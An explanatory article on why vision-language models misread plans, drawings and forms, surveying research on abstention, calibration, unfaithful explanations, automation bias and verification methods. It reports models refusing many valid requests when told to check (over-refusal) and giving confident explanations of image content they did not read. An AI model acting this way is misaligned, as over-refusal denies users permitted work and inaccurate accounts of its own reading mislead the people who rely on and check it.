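Suppose a fire has started in the kitchen of the invented office and the person walks at 1 m per second. The route through the kitchen takes 19 seconds, 10 of them in smoke with an exposure of 0.02 per second. Elsewhere the exposure is 0.001 per second, so the total exposure is $10 \times 0.02 + 9 \times 0.001 = 0.209$. The route to the west stairs takes twice as long, but its total exposure is $38 \times 0.001 = 0.038$. The model that missed the kitchen door would, by accident, have given safer directions than a model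 that read the plan perfectly and sent the person through the fire.

Safe Step handles only single-storey buildings so far, and NIST describes the work as early research. The researchers estimate that such technology could start to appear in buildings in five to ten years.

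## Why wrong readings go unnoticed

Two safeguards could have protected the hotel guest from the wrong directions, but neither is dependable. The chatbot could have replied that the photograph wasn't enough to answer the question, or the guest could have checked the reply against the plan on the wall.

### Questions that the page cannot answer

Suppose a technician asks a model for the size of valve V-23, but the drawing shows only V-21 and V-22. The right response is that the drawing doesn't show V-23. Declining to answer because the page doesn't give enough information is a form of abstention.

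*Beyond Blind Compliance* (Zhou, Wu and Chang, September 2026) tested whether models object to requests that the image cannot support. Its benchmark, VeriOCRBench, has 200 valid requests and 1,600 flawed ones. Some of the flawed requests depend on text that the researchers blurred or covered. Others mention something that isn't on the page, misstate a value, refer vaguely to one of several items, or leave out a number that the calculation needs. A model got credit for refusing or for pointing out the flaw before continuing.

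The researchers presented every request twice, the second time with an instruction to check first whether the image made the task possible.

| Model | Flaws noticed, no instruction | Flaws noticed, told to check | Valid requests refused, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.4% | 84.4% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.1% | 85.4% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.8% | 89.1% | 14.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning off | 25.3% | 96.3% | 35.0% |
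| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.4% | 61.5% | 79.5% |

So most of these models could spot the flaws but usually didn't without the instruction. The instruction also leads to refusals of valid requests, and the rarer flawed requests are, the larger the share of refusals that are mistaken. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 requests are flawed. Without the instruction, GPT-5 would flag about 8 of them and refuse none of the valid ones. With it, GPT-5 would flag 42 but also refuse about 90 valid requests, so two out of three refusals would be mistaken. That may be acceptable to someone about to open a pump, but probably not to someone sorting receipts.

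No single wording of the instruction suits every model. When told more mildly to verify only if needed, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 19.5% of valid requests instead of 79.5% and noticed more of the flaws (81.3%). GPT-4o also refused fewer valid requests (2.5% instead of 15.5%), but the share of flaws it noticed fell from 81.3% to 61.3%.

The flaws that matter most on technical pages were among the hardest to detect. When not told to check for flaws, GPT-5 pointed out 5% of the cases where something covered the necessary text, 3% of those with a misstated fact and none of the vague references. If someone asks about "the valve" on a drawing with two valves, a model like this will usually pick one without mentioning the other. Even when told to check, GPT-5 pointed out only 58.5% of the vague references. GPT-4o scored all the responses and agreed with people about 86% of the time on whether a model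 had pointed out the flaw, so small differences in these rates mean little.

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found even less abstention. They altered university-level questions with images so that nobody could answer them reliably. Under a standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2% of these and GPT-5 declined 4.9%. When the prompt spelled out consequences for wrong answers, the rates rose to 41.7% and 37.2%. That prompt also lowered GPT-5's accuracy on the answerable questions from 68.3% to 61.8%, but barely changed Claude's. Adding a second agent to review each answer made Claude decline 82.9% of the unanswerable questions, but cut its accuracy on the answerable ones from 60.7% to 38.2%.

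Madhusudhan and colleagues also report that models abstain more readily when evidence is absent than when it is degraded or contradictory. In the latter case, they try to interpret it. This is a problem with scans, where smudged digits are more common than missing pages.

### What calibration measures

Instead of refusing, a model can state how sure it is. Calibration is the agreement between this stated confidence and how often the model is right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

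$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share of correct answers in the group and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is its average confidence.

Suppose a model reads 100 valve labels. It states 95% confidence for 80 of them and gets 64 right, which is 80%. It states 60% for the other 20 and gets 12 right, which is 60%. Then

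$$\mathrm{ECE}=0.8\times|0.80-0.95|+0.2\times|0.60-0.60|=0.12$$

A technician who rechecks only the low-confidence labels will find 8 of the 24 errors and miss the other 16, which are among the labels marked 95%.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about photographs with an average confidence of 99.9% but an accuracy of 55.6%, an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.443. The paper measured confidence using the probabilities the model computed for its words. These tend towards 100% for very short answers, so the method may exaggerate the problem.

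A low ECE can also mislead. If a model reads 90% of labels correctly and gives every label 90% confidence, its ECE is zero, but the technician can't tell from the confidence which labels to recheck. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 means the confidence is no better than chance at separating them, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The AUROC for the 100 valve labels is 0.59.

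### Confidence on documents and images

Results on real documents are not much better. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, bank researchers Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite extract values such as dates and totals from invoices and order forms. The models' stated confidence distinguished right values from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.74. If no more than 10% of accepted values could be wrong, the researchers could use stated confidence alone to accept between 0.1% and 7.0% of values without human review. Only 52% to 64% of all the extracted values were right, so a more accurate model would allow more to be accepted.

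In one example, Gemini mistook the time stamp on a printout for the date of issue and stated 94% confidence. The mistake was about which date to use, so a better scan would not have helped.

Asking again did not expose such errors either. Jin and colleagues queried each document five times and used the agreement between the answers as a measure of confidence, but this did no better than the stated confidence figure. They explain that models often return the same wrong value every time, much as one of the faulty Xerox machines repeated its digit swaps.

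*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) reports similar results for an older model, GPT-4o, which got 26.6% of invoice fields wrong. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.692 at predicting which fields were correct. Kumar argues that a model's confidence is about the text it has produced, while many errors come from problems in the document, such as an illegible patch or an ambiguous layout.

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested whether models stay confident as an image gets worse. They added computer-generated fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small open models to name the object in a red box from four options. When visibility was down to about 2 metres, four of the models did no better than guessing, yet their average stated confidence was between 61% and 100%. The fifth was underconfident throughout.

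Letting the models decline to answer worked better. When one of the options was "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the models started choosing it at about the point where their accuracy fell. When the option was just "I don't know", one model started choosing it later. Larger models may behave differently, and results for fog may not apply to bad scans, but the result suggests that a prompt should include an option to decline that gives the specific reason.

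*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that the probabilities a model assigns to its words can reveal errors even when the confidence it states hardly changes. Most chatbot users never see those probabilities.

Leading models have become better calibrated on some tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that models from June 2026 overstated their accuracy on this task by up to 29 percentage points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, in the July group, was off by 0.1 points. But GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was only 8.5 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so its confidence was still a weak guide to whether an individual answer was correct.

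The same model did much worse in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering by AI agents that is not specific to images. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated. Good calibration on one task is therefore little reason to expect it on another, such as reading floor plans.

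Wrong readings may go unnoticed because a model's stated confidence can depend little on its description of the image. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL-4B describe an image, reason about it, answer and state its confidence. When they replaced the description with a different one, the confidence hardly changed in about 40% of comparisons. Confidence also changed little after phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck", staying within 2 points in 78.5% of cases. When they hid the whole line of reasoning, confidence went up.

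A version of the model with extra calibration training was even less sensitive to the description, with hardly any change in 82% to 90% of comparisons. A model can get a low expected calibration error (ECE) by learning how often it is right on a type of question, whether or not it has read a particular page correctly.

### Explanations of things that are not there

A user who doubts an answer may ask the model to explain it. For the leaking pump P-1, the model might reply, "The line runs left from P-1, passes the crossing and ends at V-22." The model generates this explanation in the same way as the answer, one likely piece of text after another, even though it sounds like a report of tracing the line. Once "V-22" is in the conversation, a description of a line ending at V-22 is likely, whatever the drawing shows.

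In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues asked models questions without supplying the images and found no noticeable difference between the models' descriptions of missing images and of real ones. The invented details included car number plates and expiry dates. The small text-only model they trained on X-ray questions also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. A detailed description is therefore not evidence that the model used the image, or even that it received one.

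VeriOCRBench tests models on documents and scores both whether a model notices a flaw and whether it gives the right reason for objecting. When told to check, GPT-5 noticed 84.4% of the flaws but gave the right reason for only 76.9% of all flaws, so about one in eleven of its justified objections gave the wrong reason. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, nearly nine in ten justified objections did. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a request referred to an "Economist's Commentary" that was not on the page. GPT-5 first answered as if it were there. When told to check, it refused, but said the commentary was illegible rather than missing.

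The mismatch also occurs when the answer is right. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) gives examples in which a model answers correctly after describing things that are not in the image. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found that when models include visual information in their reasoning, it has little effect on their answers. In some cases in *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), a model attended to the right part of the image, but its explanation contradicted what was there.

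An explanation is still useful as a list of claims to check. If the model answers "V-22, on the line from T-2" instead of just "V-22", a worker who knows that P-1 pumps caustic soda from T-1 has a reason to stop. The extra detail helps only if someone compares it with the drawing.

### People who check an AI's values

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine did not mention. A worker makes the first error by closing V-22 because the model named it, and the second by leaving V-35 open because the model left it out.

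In the most relevant experiment, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025, *Bias in the Loop*) showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. They gave a value with each table, supposedly from an AI, and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves and included errors like those they had seen language models make.

| Planted error | People who caught it |
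|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Real value from the wrong row or column | about 77% |
| Value that breaks the rules of the task | 31% |

In the invented torque table, these would be a misread digit, a value taken from the M14 row instead of the M16 row, and an overlooked footnote about stainless steel. Conditions favoured the participants, who had instructions and examples, knew that their job was to find errors, and had only one value per table to check. They still missed nearly a quarter of the values taken from the wrong cell.

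The experiment doesn't show how much of this was automation bias, because everyone saw a suggested value. Some people might have picked the wrong cell without a suggestion. The low score for the third type of error probably reflects the difficulty of the rules more than trust in the AI, since only 21% of people accepted a correct suggestion on another table that required the same kind of knowledge.

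Participants' attitudes to AI are better evidence of bias. About half had answered questions about AI at least a week earlier, and those who viewed it favourably missed more errors. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. Requiring people to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one made them reject fewer wrong values but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall.

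Other experiments isolate the effect of advice by having people answer alone first. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), participants assessed 20 stained tissue slides alone and then again with AI advice. The researchers counted how often participants changed a correct assessment to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice.

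*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used the same idea with an identification task, comparing people at the US Military Academy with the general public. One group abandoned their own answer for wrong advice in 9.0% of cases, and the other did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

People do not always believe what a machine tells them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that nine studies found automation bias and four did not. The evidence of bias was weaker when experts worked on realistic tasks from their own field. An engineer who knows the plant would probably catch more errors than Beck's participants, but a hotel guest doesn't have that kind of knowledge of the building.

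A model can affect people's judgement even when it abstains. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that holding back uncertain advice reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, where a person misses a real problem.

### When checking costs as much as reading

People in Beck's experiment spent about 55 seconds on each table on average, and no more time on wrong values than on right ones. They presumably spent most of it finding the right row and column, which they would also have done without a suggestion. If checking takes as long as the original task, a user who checks everything saves no time by using the model.

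How hard an answer is to check depends on the question. If a model answers "210 N·m, row M16, column dry", a person can find that cell in a few seconds. If it answers that V-21 isolates P-1, the only sure way to check the drawing is to follow the line from the pump to the valve, which is the work the person wanted to avoid. A claim that V-21 is the only valve to close is harder still to check, because the person has to follow every branch, including those that continue on another sheet.

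The difficulty of checking an answer may explain why explanations help in some settings and not in others. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they reduce overreliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also names the difficulty of checking as a possible cause of automation bias, which can occur even when people have only one task to do.

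### A long run of right answers

Checking also seems less worthwhile after the model has been right many times. This is partly reasonable. If someone starts with no idea of the error rate and then sees $n$ right answers in a row, a standard estimate of the chance that the next one is wrong is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

After three right answers it is 20%, and after 50 it is about 2%.

But users count silent errors as right answers. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time, and a user checks one answer in ten and catches 77% of the errors in those. The share of answers in which the user notices an error is

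$$0.05\times0.1\times0.77\approx0.4\%$$

The user notices one error in about 260 answers, although the model has made 13. Checking less makes the model appear more accurate, which gives the user a reason to check even less.

The earlier questions may also have been easier, or the model may not have needed the image. Ahmed and colleagues gave five commercial models questions from ten fields without the images. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. Any single model would score lower, and some answers were lucky guesses. Still, as with tests on familiar diagrams, a run of right answers may be weak evidence of how well the model reads.

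*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises Parasuraman and Manzey's review of automation in aviation, medicine and the military, which attributes over-reliance to how people divide their attention. People are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot else to think about, as a technician does in the middle of a repair.

There is less direct evidence for documents. Beck and colleagues made the first three values either all correct or all wrong, and this did not affect how well people checked the next seven. But three values is a short run, and the participants had no other task. Beck and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

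### Good averages and wrong pages

A high score can make a model look safer than it is, because most scores count single values while people often need the whole page to be right. *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,777 one-page US government forms filled with invented data. Half of the forms had 11 or fewer fields. The last column applies the same calculation as for the 40-cell table to a form with 11 fields, assuming errors are independent.

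| Model | Fields right | Forms entirely right | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0% | 82.8% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 96.6% | 78.2% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 64.3% | 56% |
| NuExtract 2.0 (2 billion parameters) | 90.8% | 52.7% | 35% |

GPT-4o got almost 95% of the fields right but made at least one mistake on more than a third of the forms. The weaker models did better than the last column predicts, which suggests that their errors cluster on certain forms. The answer key is also wrong for an estimated 1.5% of fields, so the best models probably completed more forms correctly than the table shows. But these were clean, computer-filled pages, and scans of forms filled in by hand would be harder.

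Averages over different kinds of documents also hide failures. In *ExtractBench* (2026), more than half of the systems scored above 90% on short business documents, but the commercial multimodal models scored below 40% on long ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.1% on the long documents when it worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the way a system uses a model can matter a great deal. The low scores came mainly from missing entries, which a person will not find by checking each extracted value against the document.

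## Checks that catch or prevent misreadings

The easiest check is to ask the model to look again, but the same model often makes the same mistake on the same image. Extra reasoning can also replace a correct reading with a wrong one. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, tested models on 781 generated pictures containing a misspelt word where the scene suggests the usual spelling, such as a sign reading "dolphiin" beside a dolphin. Two Qwen3-VL models that reason before answering gave the usual spelling 17 to 18 percentage points more often than the versions that answer directly. For the printed word "uher", one model's reasoning began with the right letters and ended with "usher". A third, much larger pair showed no difference.

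A second look is more useful if something changes, such as the picture the model receives, the type of file or the reader.

### Cropping and code tools

Cropping can preserve detail that resizing would remove. If a user uploads a whole A1 sheet to a recent Claude model, resizing leaves 2.5 mm lettering 6.8 pixels high. If the user cuts the sheet into 16 equal pieces and uploads them separately, the letters are 27 pixels high, provided the scan has at least about 280 dots per inch.

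Cropping also removes surroundings that suggest a more likely word. When Cheng and colleagues cropped their pictures to the misspelt word, GPT-5.2 copied it correctly 89.9% of the time, up from 67.4%, and gave the usual spelling 5.6% of the time, down from 29.6%. Painting the surroundings grey without enlarging the word raised accuracy to 84.3%, so about three quarters of the gain came from hiding the scene. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the grey version worked better than the crop.

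Some models can crop images and run code on them. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gives scores with and without these tools, and also gives scores for the earlier Mythos Preview.

| Test | Mythos Preview, no tools | Mythos Preview, tools | Mythos 5, no tools | Mythos 5, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv, reasoning questions | 86.2% | 92.5% | 88.9% | 93.5% |
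| ChartMuseum (varied charts) | 80.7% | 92.2% | 85.9% | 93.2% |
| ChartQAPro (charts and infographics) | 71.2% | 73.6% | 71.6% | 72.9% |
| LAB-Bench FigQA (biology figures) | 82.4% | 89.3% | 88.9% | 90.7% |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 70.3% | 85.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a screen) | 79.3% | 93.0% | 87.3% | 90.7% |

Fable 5, the public version, has the same weights as Mythos 5, so the CharXiv scores should apply to it too. However, its safeguards lowered its score on the biology figures.

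Tools removed about half of Mythos 5's errors on ChartMuseum but only one in twenty on ChartQAPro. ChartQAPro includes hypothetical questions and questions that the chart can't answer, and looking more closely at the chart may not help much with those.

Results on ScreenSpot-Pro suggest that cropping makes up for lost resolution. Mythos Preview gained 13.7 points from tools, while Mythos 5 gained 3.4. Anthropic had limited images to 1,568 pixels on the long edge for Mythos Preview, the older model, and 2,576 for Mythos 5, so Mythos Preview had more detail to recover.

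The card doesn't separate the effect of cropping from that of code. On GDP.pdf, the tools included access to the PDF file, so the model could extract text without reading the image. The test without tools also cut off files that were too large for Anthropic's interface, which probably widened the gap between results with and without tools.

A model can also use code to redraw what it has read and compare the result with the original. In the BenchCAD test, models write code to reproduce a machine part from pictures. Mythos 5's overlap with the true shape rose from 0.379 to 0.650 when it could render and inspect its attempts.

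A crop helps only if it contains everything needed to answer the question. Cheng and colleagues had already marked the right word with a red box, but on the complete engineering sheets of *LED-BENCH*, accuracy on mechanical drawings fell when the model chose which regions to reread. A crop of the M16 row in the invented torque table would leave out the unit in the heading and the footnote about stainless steel. If a long pipe runs through several crops, the model has to find it again in each one. If the original photograph is blurred, cropping only enlarges the blur.

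### Reading connections from the CAD file

If a drawing still exists as a CAD file, software can read the file instead of an image. The file stores each line as an object with exact endpoints, so a program can work out which lines meet without tracing them visually.

*Beyond Pixels* (Ma, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking electrical drawings from a regional power company. A program reads the lines, text and symbols in the file and, with help from a language model, builds a graph with components as nodes. It connects two components with an edge if their endpoints lie within a set distance of each other, unless the lines merely cross. A multimodal model then turns a written rule into a query, and ordinary code runs the query on the graph.

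One rule concerns current transformers, which are devices for measuring current. The output circuit of each must connect to ground at exactly one point. The code takes the relevant part of the graph, $V_t$, and counts the ground symbols in it:

$$g=\sum_{v\in V_t}\mathbf{1}[\text{type}(v)=\text{ground}]$$

If $g$ is 1, the drawing passes. If $g$ is 0, the ground is missing, and if it is 2 or more, there are too many grounds. Models that worked from the image recognised the transformers and the ground symbols but couldn't tell that two of the grounds belonged to the same circuit.

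The researchers scored six models on ten kinds of fault, so each fault counts for 10 points.

| Model | Image only | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 60% |
| GLM-4.5V | 0% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0% | 10% |
| Average | 12% | 47% |

The image-only average of 12% is far below the 50% expected from guessing between "compliant" and "violating", although the paper describes these results as near chance. The models may have called most of the faulty drawings compliant, or a right answer may also have had to locate the fault.

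Even with the graph, the models failed more than half of the checks. None of them found the open circuit, a break in a line. The program may have closed the break, since it treats nearby endpoints as joined. With the graph, GPT-5 also failed two checks that it had passed from the image alone.

The code that ran the queries accounted for more than half of the improvement. When the models had to interpret the graph themselves, the average fell from 47% to about 28%. Similarly, giving models the vector code of home plans without a program to search it had mixed results.

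This method cannot help with a paper scan, because a scan stores only the colour of each pixel and has no line objects or endpoints. Where two pipes cross, their dark pixels run together, so software would first have to decide which arm of the crossing belongs to which pipe, which is the step where models go wrong. Saving the scan as a PDF or placing it in a CAD program doesn't restore the missing information. Even when a CAD file exists, it may lack changes that someone wrote by hand on the paper copy.

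### Floor plans in stages

Without a CAD file, a system has to start from the image, but it can work in stages and check the results in between. Ayanzadeh and Oates built two such systems for blind and low-vision people. The first, described in *Floorplan2Guide* (2025), used OCR software to read the room labels and a model to turn the plan into a graph of rooms and doors. The model then wrote directions from the graph.

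*LLM-Guided Agentic Floor Plan Parsing for Accessible Indoor Navigation*, from April 2026, describes the second system. An object detector finds the doors, a model proposes a graph, and another stage checks it. If the graph fails the check, the model tries again, up to twice. A search algorithm then finds the route, a model puts it into words, and a last stage looks for hazards such as dead ends and passages narrower than 90 cm.

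One sighted person tested both systems by following their directions in a university building. The table shows how many of 13 routes of each length succeeded. The rows for image only and for the graph, with or without worked examples, show results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Floor and method | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First floor, image only | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| First floor, graph | 11 | 9 | 7 |
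| First floor, graph and five worked examples | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| First floor, April 2026 system | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Third floor, image only | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Third floor, graph | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Third floor, April 2026 system | 10 | 8 | 5 |

The graph helped a little, though many of the differences were only one or two routes. On the first floor, the April system matched the older system when the older system's prompt included five worked examples, so the added stages had no visible advantage there over a better prompt. On the third floor, 8 of the 13 long routes still failed.

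The graph checks catch some errors much better than others. They test whether a person can reach every room, whether any room has no connections, whether links run both ways and match the detected doors, and whether linked rooms are unusually far apart. On the invented office plan, missing the door between the kitchen and the east stairs leaves the stairs with no connection, so the checks would flag the error. The false door between the storeroom and the stairs leaves every room connected. Only the comparison with the detected doors could expose it, and that comparison fails if the detector made the same mistake. The false door, which sends someone into a dead end, is therefore harder to catch than the missed door, which causes a detour.

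The pipeline's rules can also introduce errors. The April system links each detected door to the two rooms whose centres are nearest. Suppose an office door opens onto a long corridor and is 3 m from the centre of its own office, 5 m from the centre of the next office and 15 m from the centre of the corridor. The rule would link the two offices instead of the office and the corridor.

The route search has a similar weakness. It is a breadth-first search, which checks every room one door away, then every room two doors away, and so on. This finds the route with the fewest doors, which may not be the shortest walk. In the invented office, a search for the exit with the fewest doors would return the west stairs, which are two doors and 38 m away, even though the east stairs are three doors and 19 m away.

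### Twenty-four readings of one plan

Another way to reduce errors is to have a model read the same plan many times and combine the results. In *SIM 2.0*, Brhanemesqel and Manduchi (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro's image model redraw each floor plan 24 times, with blue rooms, green walls, red doors and a white exterior. Each pixel of the final image took the most common colour at that position across the 24 versions. Ordinary code then extracted the rooms and walls and worked out which rooms each door connects.

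The researchers tested the system on 200 home plans. For 100 of them, they also varied the number of readings, with these F1 scores.

| Readings | Doors | Pairs of rooms joined by a door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.1 | 63.7 |
| 3 | 80.8 | 83.5 |
| 6 | 86.5 | 89.2 |
| 12 | 92.8 | 94.4 |
| 24 | 95.9 | 97.6 |

Connections improved most. A false door may appear in one place in one reading and somewhere else in the next, so a vote removes both. Asked to list the walls and rooms directly in one attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored an F1 of 10.3 for walls, compared with 97.3 for the full system. The scoring required positions to be within 1% of the plan's size. When the researchers allowed 5%, the direct method still scored only 50.6.

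The full system's scores are slightly inflated. Brhanemesqel and Manduchi ran the true plans through the same extraction code before comparing, so mistakes that the code makes on both versions don't count. Even so, 2.4% of the connections the system reported were false. If such errors are independent, a plan with ten connections has about a 22% chance of at least one false connection ($1-0.976^{10}$). On one hand-drawn plan, the system added two doors that weren't there.

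The bigger problem for evacuation is that the four colours have no category for stairs, so the system turns them into walls or background. It could find a route between two rooms but might mark the only way down as a wall. Each plan also requires 24 calls to the model.

### When three readers share their errors

Suppose three readers each misread a label 10% of the time, and the majority decides. The vote can go wrong only if at least two of them are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is

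$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=0.028$$

or 2.8%. This is an upper limit, because two wrong readers may give different answers, and then neither has a majority. But if all three make the same errors on the same labels, the vote is wrong 10% of the time and the two extra readings achieve nothing.

Real readers probably fall in between. Suppose 5% of labels mislead all three readers in the same way, accounting for half of each reader's errors, and the other half are independent. The majority is then wrong up to 5.8% of the time. Voting increases errors on labels that most readers get wrong. If a smudged label could only be NO or NC and each reader has an independent 60% chance of choosing the wrong one, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

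*Combining Synthetic and Real Data for Low-Resource Historical OCR* (2026) reports a test of text recognisers on about 750 words in Manchu, a historical language of China. The best single recogniser made 28 errors, and voting by three recognisers reduced these to 13. In six of the 13, all three had produced the same wrong word. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been expected to be wrong on fewer than one word, even if each had been wrong 10% of the time. A person who checked only the 67 words on which the recognisers disagreed, 9% of the total, could have reduced the errors to six.

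The largest comparisons of language models use text questions instead of images. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

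Coming from a different company is therefore weak evidence that a second model reads documents independently of the first. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how similar two models are by compressing their answers to open-ended questions together and seeing how much the answers had in common. They then measured how much the models' errors agreed on separate tests, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. Agreement was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Choosing dissimilar models may therefore roughly halve the agreement above chance, but it doesn't remove it.

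Some evidence suggests that models share weaknesses with images too. Zhang compared six open models and found that they tended to ignore the relevant part of the image on the same questions. The average rank correlation between models was 0.40, where 0 would mean no relationship. The paper shows six questions that three models all answered wrongly with over 99% confidence. These are illustrations, so they don't show how common such cases are, but a vote among those three models would have been wrong on all six.

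Running one model several times is less reliable for reading text than SIM 2.0's results might suggest. In *Consensus Entropy*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) had older models each read text in images three times and take a majority vote. Voting scored an average of 828 out of 1,000, compared with 852 for a single reading. The drop may be due to the more random setting used for the repeated readings. Another way of combining three readings produced a gain of about 2%. Redrawing a whole floor plan probably produces more random errors that a vote can remove than reading text does.

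The same researchers tested two ways of using a second model to check a transcript. The second model either rated the first model's transcript against the page, or transcribed the page itself so that software could measure how much the two transcripts differed. On 1,000 PDF pages that people had graded, comparing transcripts identified the quality of the first one with an F1 of 48.0 to 51.3, while rating scored 36.1 to 40.0. Rating did better on nearly perfect pages with two of the three models, but comparing did better on the bad pages, which are the ones a check needs to find. An F1 of about 50 still means that many pages were misclassified.

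### Pointing to the source

A person can check an answer faster if the model marks where it came from. This helps most when the model takes a value from the wrong cell. If the technician asked about M16, a box around the M14 row shows the mistake at once.

But models often mark the wrong place when asked to show their evidence. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about PDFs that averaged 41 pages. Each model had to answer and draw boxes around its evidence.

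| Model | Average grade for the answer | Answer and source both right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 81.3 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |

The first column allows partial credit, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable, but the gaps between them are too large for partial credit to explain. Qwen's answers were almost as good as Gemini's, but its boxes would have been little use to anyone checking those answers.

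Models have trouble pointing to their evidence partly because they have to produce coordinates. In *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) had models quote the supporting text instead, and software found the matching region. The share of the evidence found rose from at most 8% to between 26% and 47%, and models gave a right answer with the wrong source roughly half as often. A user of an ordinary chatbot can do something similar by asking for the exact row label, column heading and footnote, then looking them up on the page.

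Quoted text can't show where a pipe runs, because the line has no words on it, and a box around V-22 shows only that V-22 is on the drawing. To check a connection, it is better to ask the model to list every valve, junction and crossing along the route in order. The person checking then has to trace the line against that list, which takes longer but does test the answer.

### Blind double entry

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people saw a suggested value before checking the table, and they missed nearly a quarter of the suggestions taken from the wrong cell. Blind double entry avoids the suggestion by having a person read the value from the page and write it down before seeing the model's answer. The person then compares the two.

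Suppose the model misreads 10% of values and the person 5%, independently. They are both wrong on 0.5% of values, and comparing their readings misses an error only if they also give the same wrong value. They disagree on at least 14% of values, and a third reading or a better copy of the page can settle those disagreements.

This takes as much time as reading the page without a model, so it makes sense only for the few values where a mistake would be serious, such as the torque for a particular bolt or the valve to close before opening a pump. For the most critical values, a second person can replace the model, because two people are less likely than two models to share habits from training.

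Two readers can still make the same mistake when they work from the same bad page. If a smudge makes a 3 look like an 8, both may write 8. If neither knows that the starred torque is different for stainless steel, both will write 210. Giving the second reader a better scan or the paper original helps, as does choosing someone who knows the rules for that kind of drawing. A reader who can't make out a character should leave it blank, since two guesses may agree by chance.

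### Walking the site

An answer can pass all of these checks and still be wrong if the page itself is wrong, as in the Xerox scan with the altered room sizes. Measuring the rooms would reveal the error.

On a site walk, a person compares the answer with the actual building or equipment. The hotel guest can walk to the staircase on the first evening and find the wall across the corridor. The worker at pump P-1 can follow the pipe back from the pump and will reach V-21, although the model named V-22. The worker would also find a branch that continues on another sheet, or notice that a contractor has removed a bypass valve.

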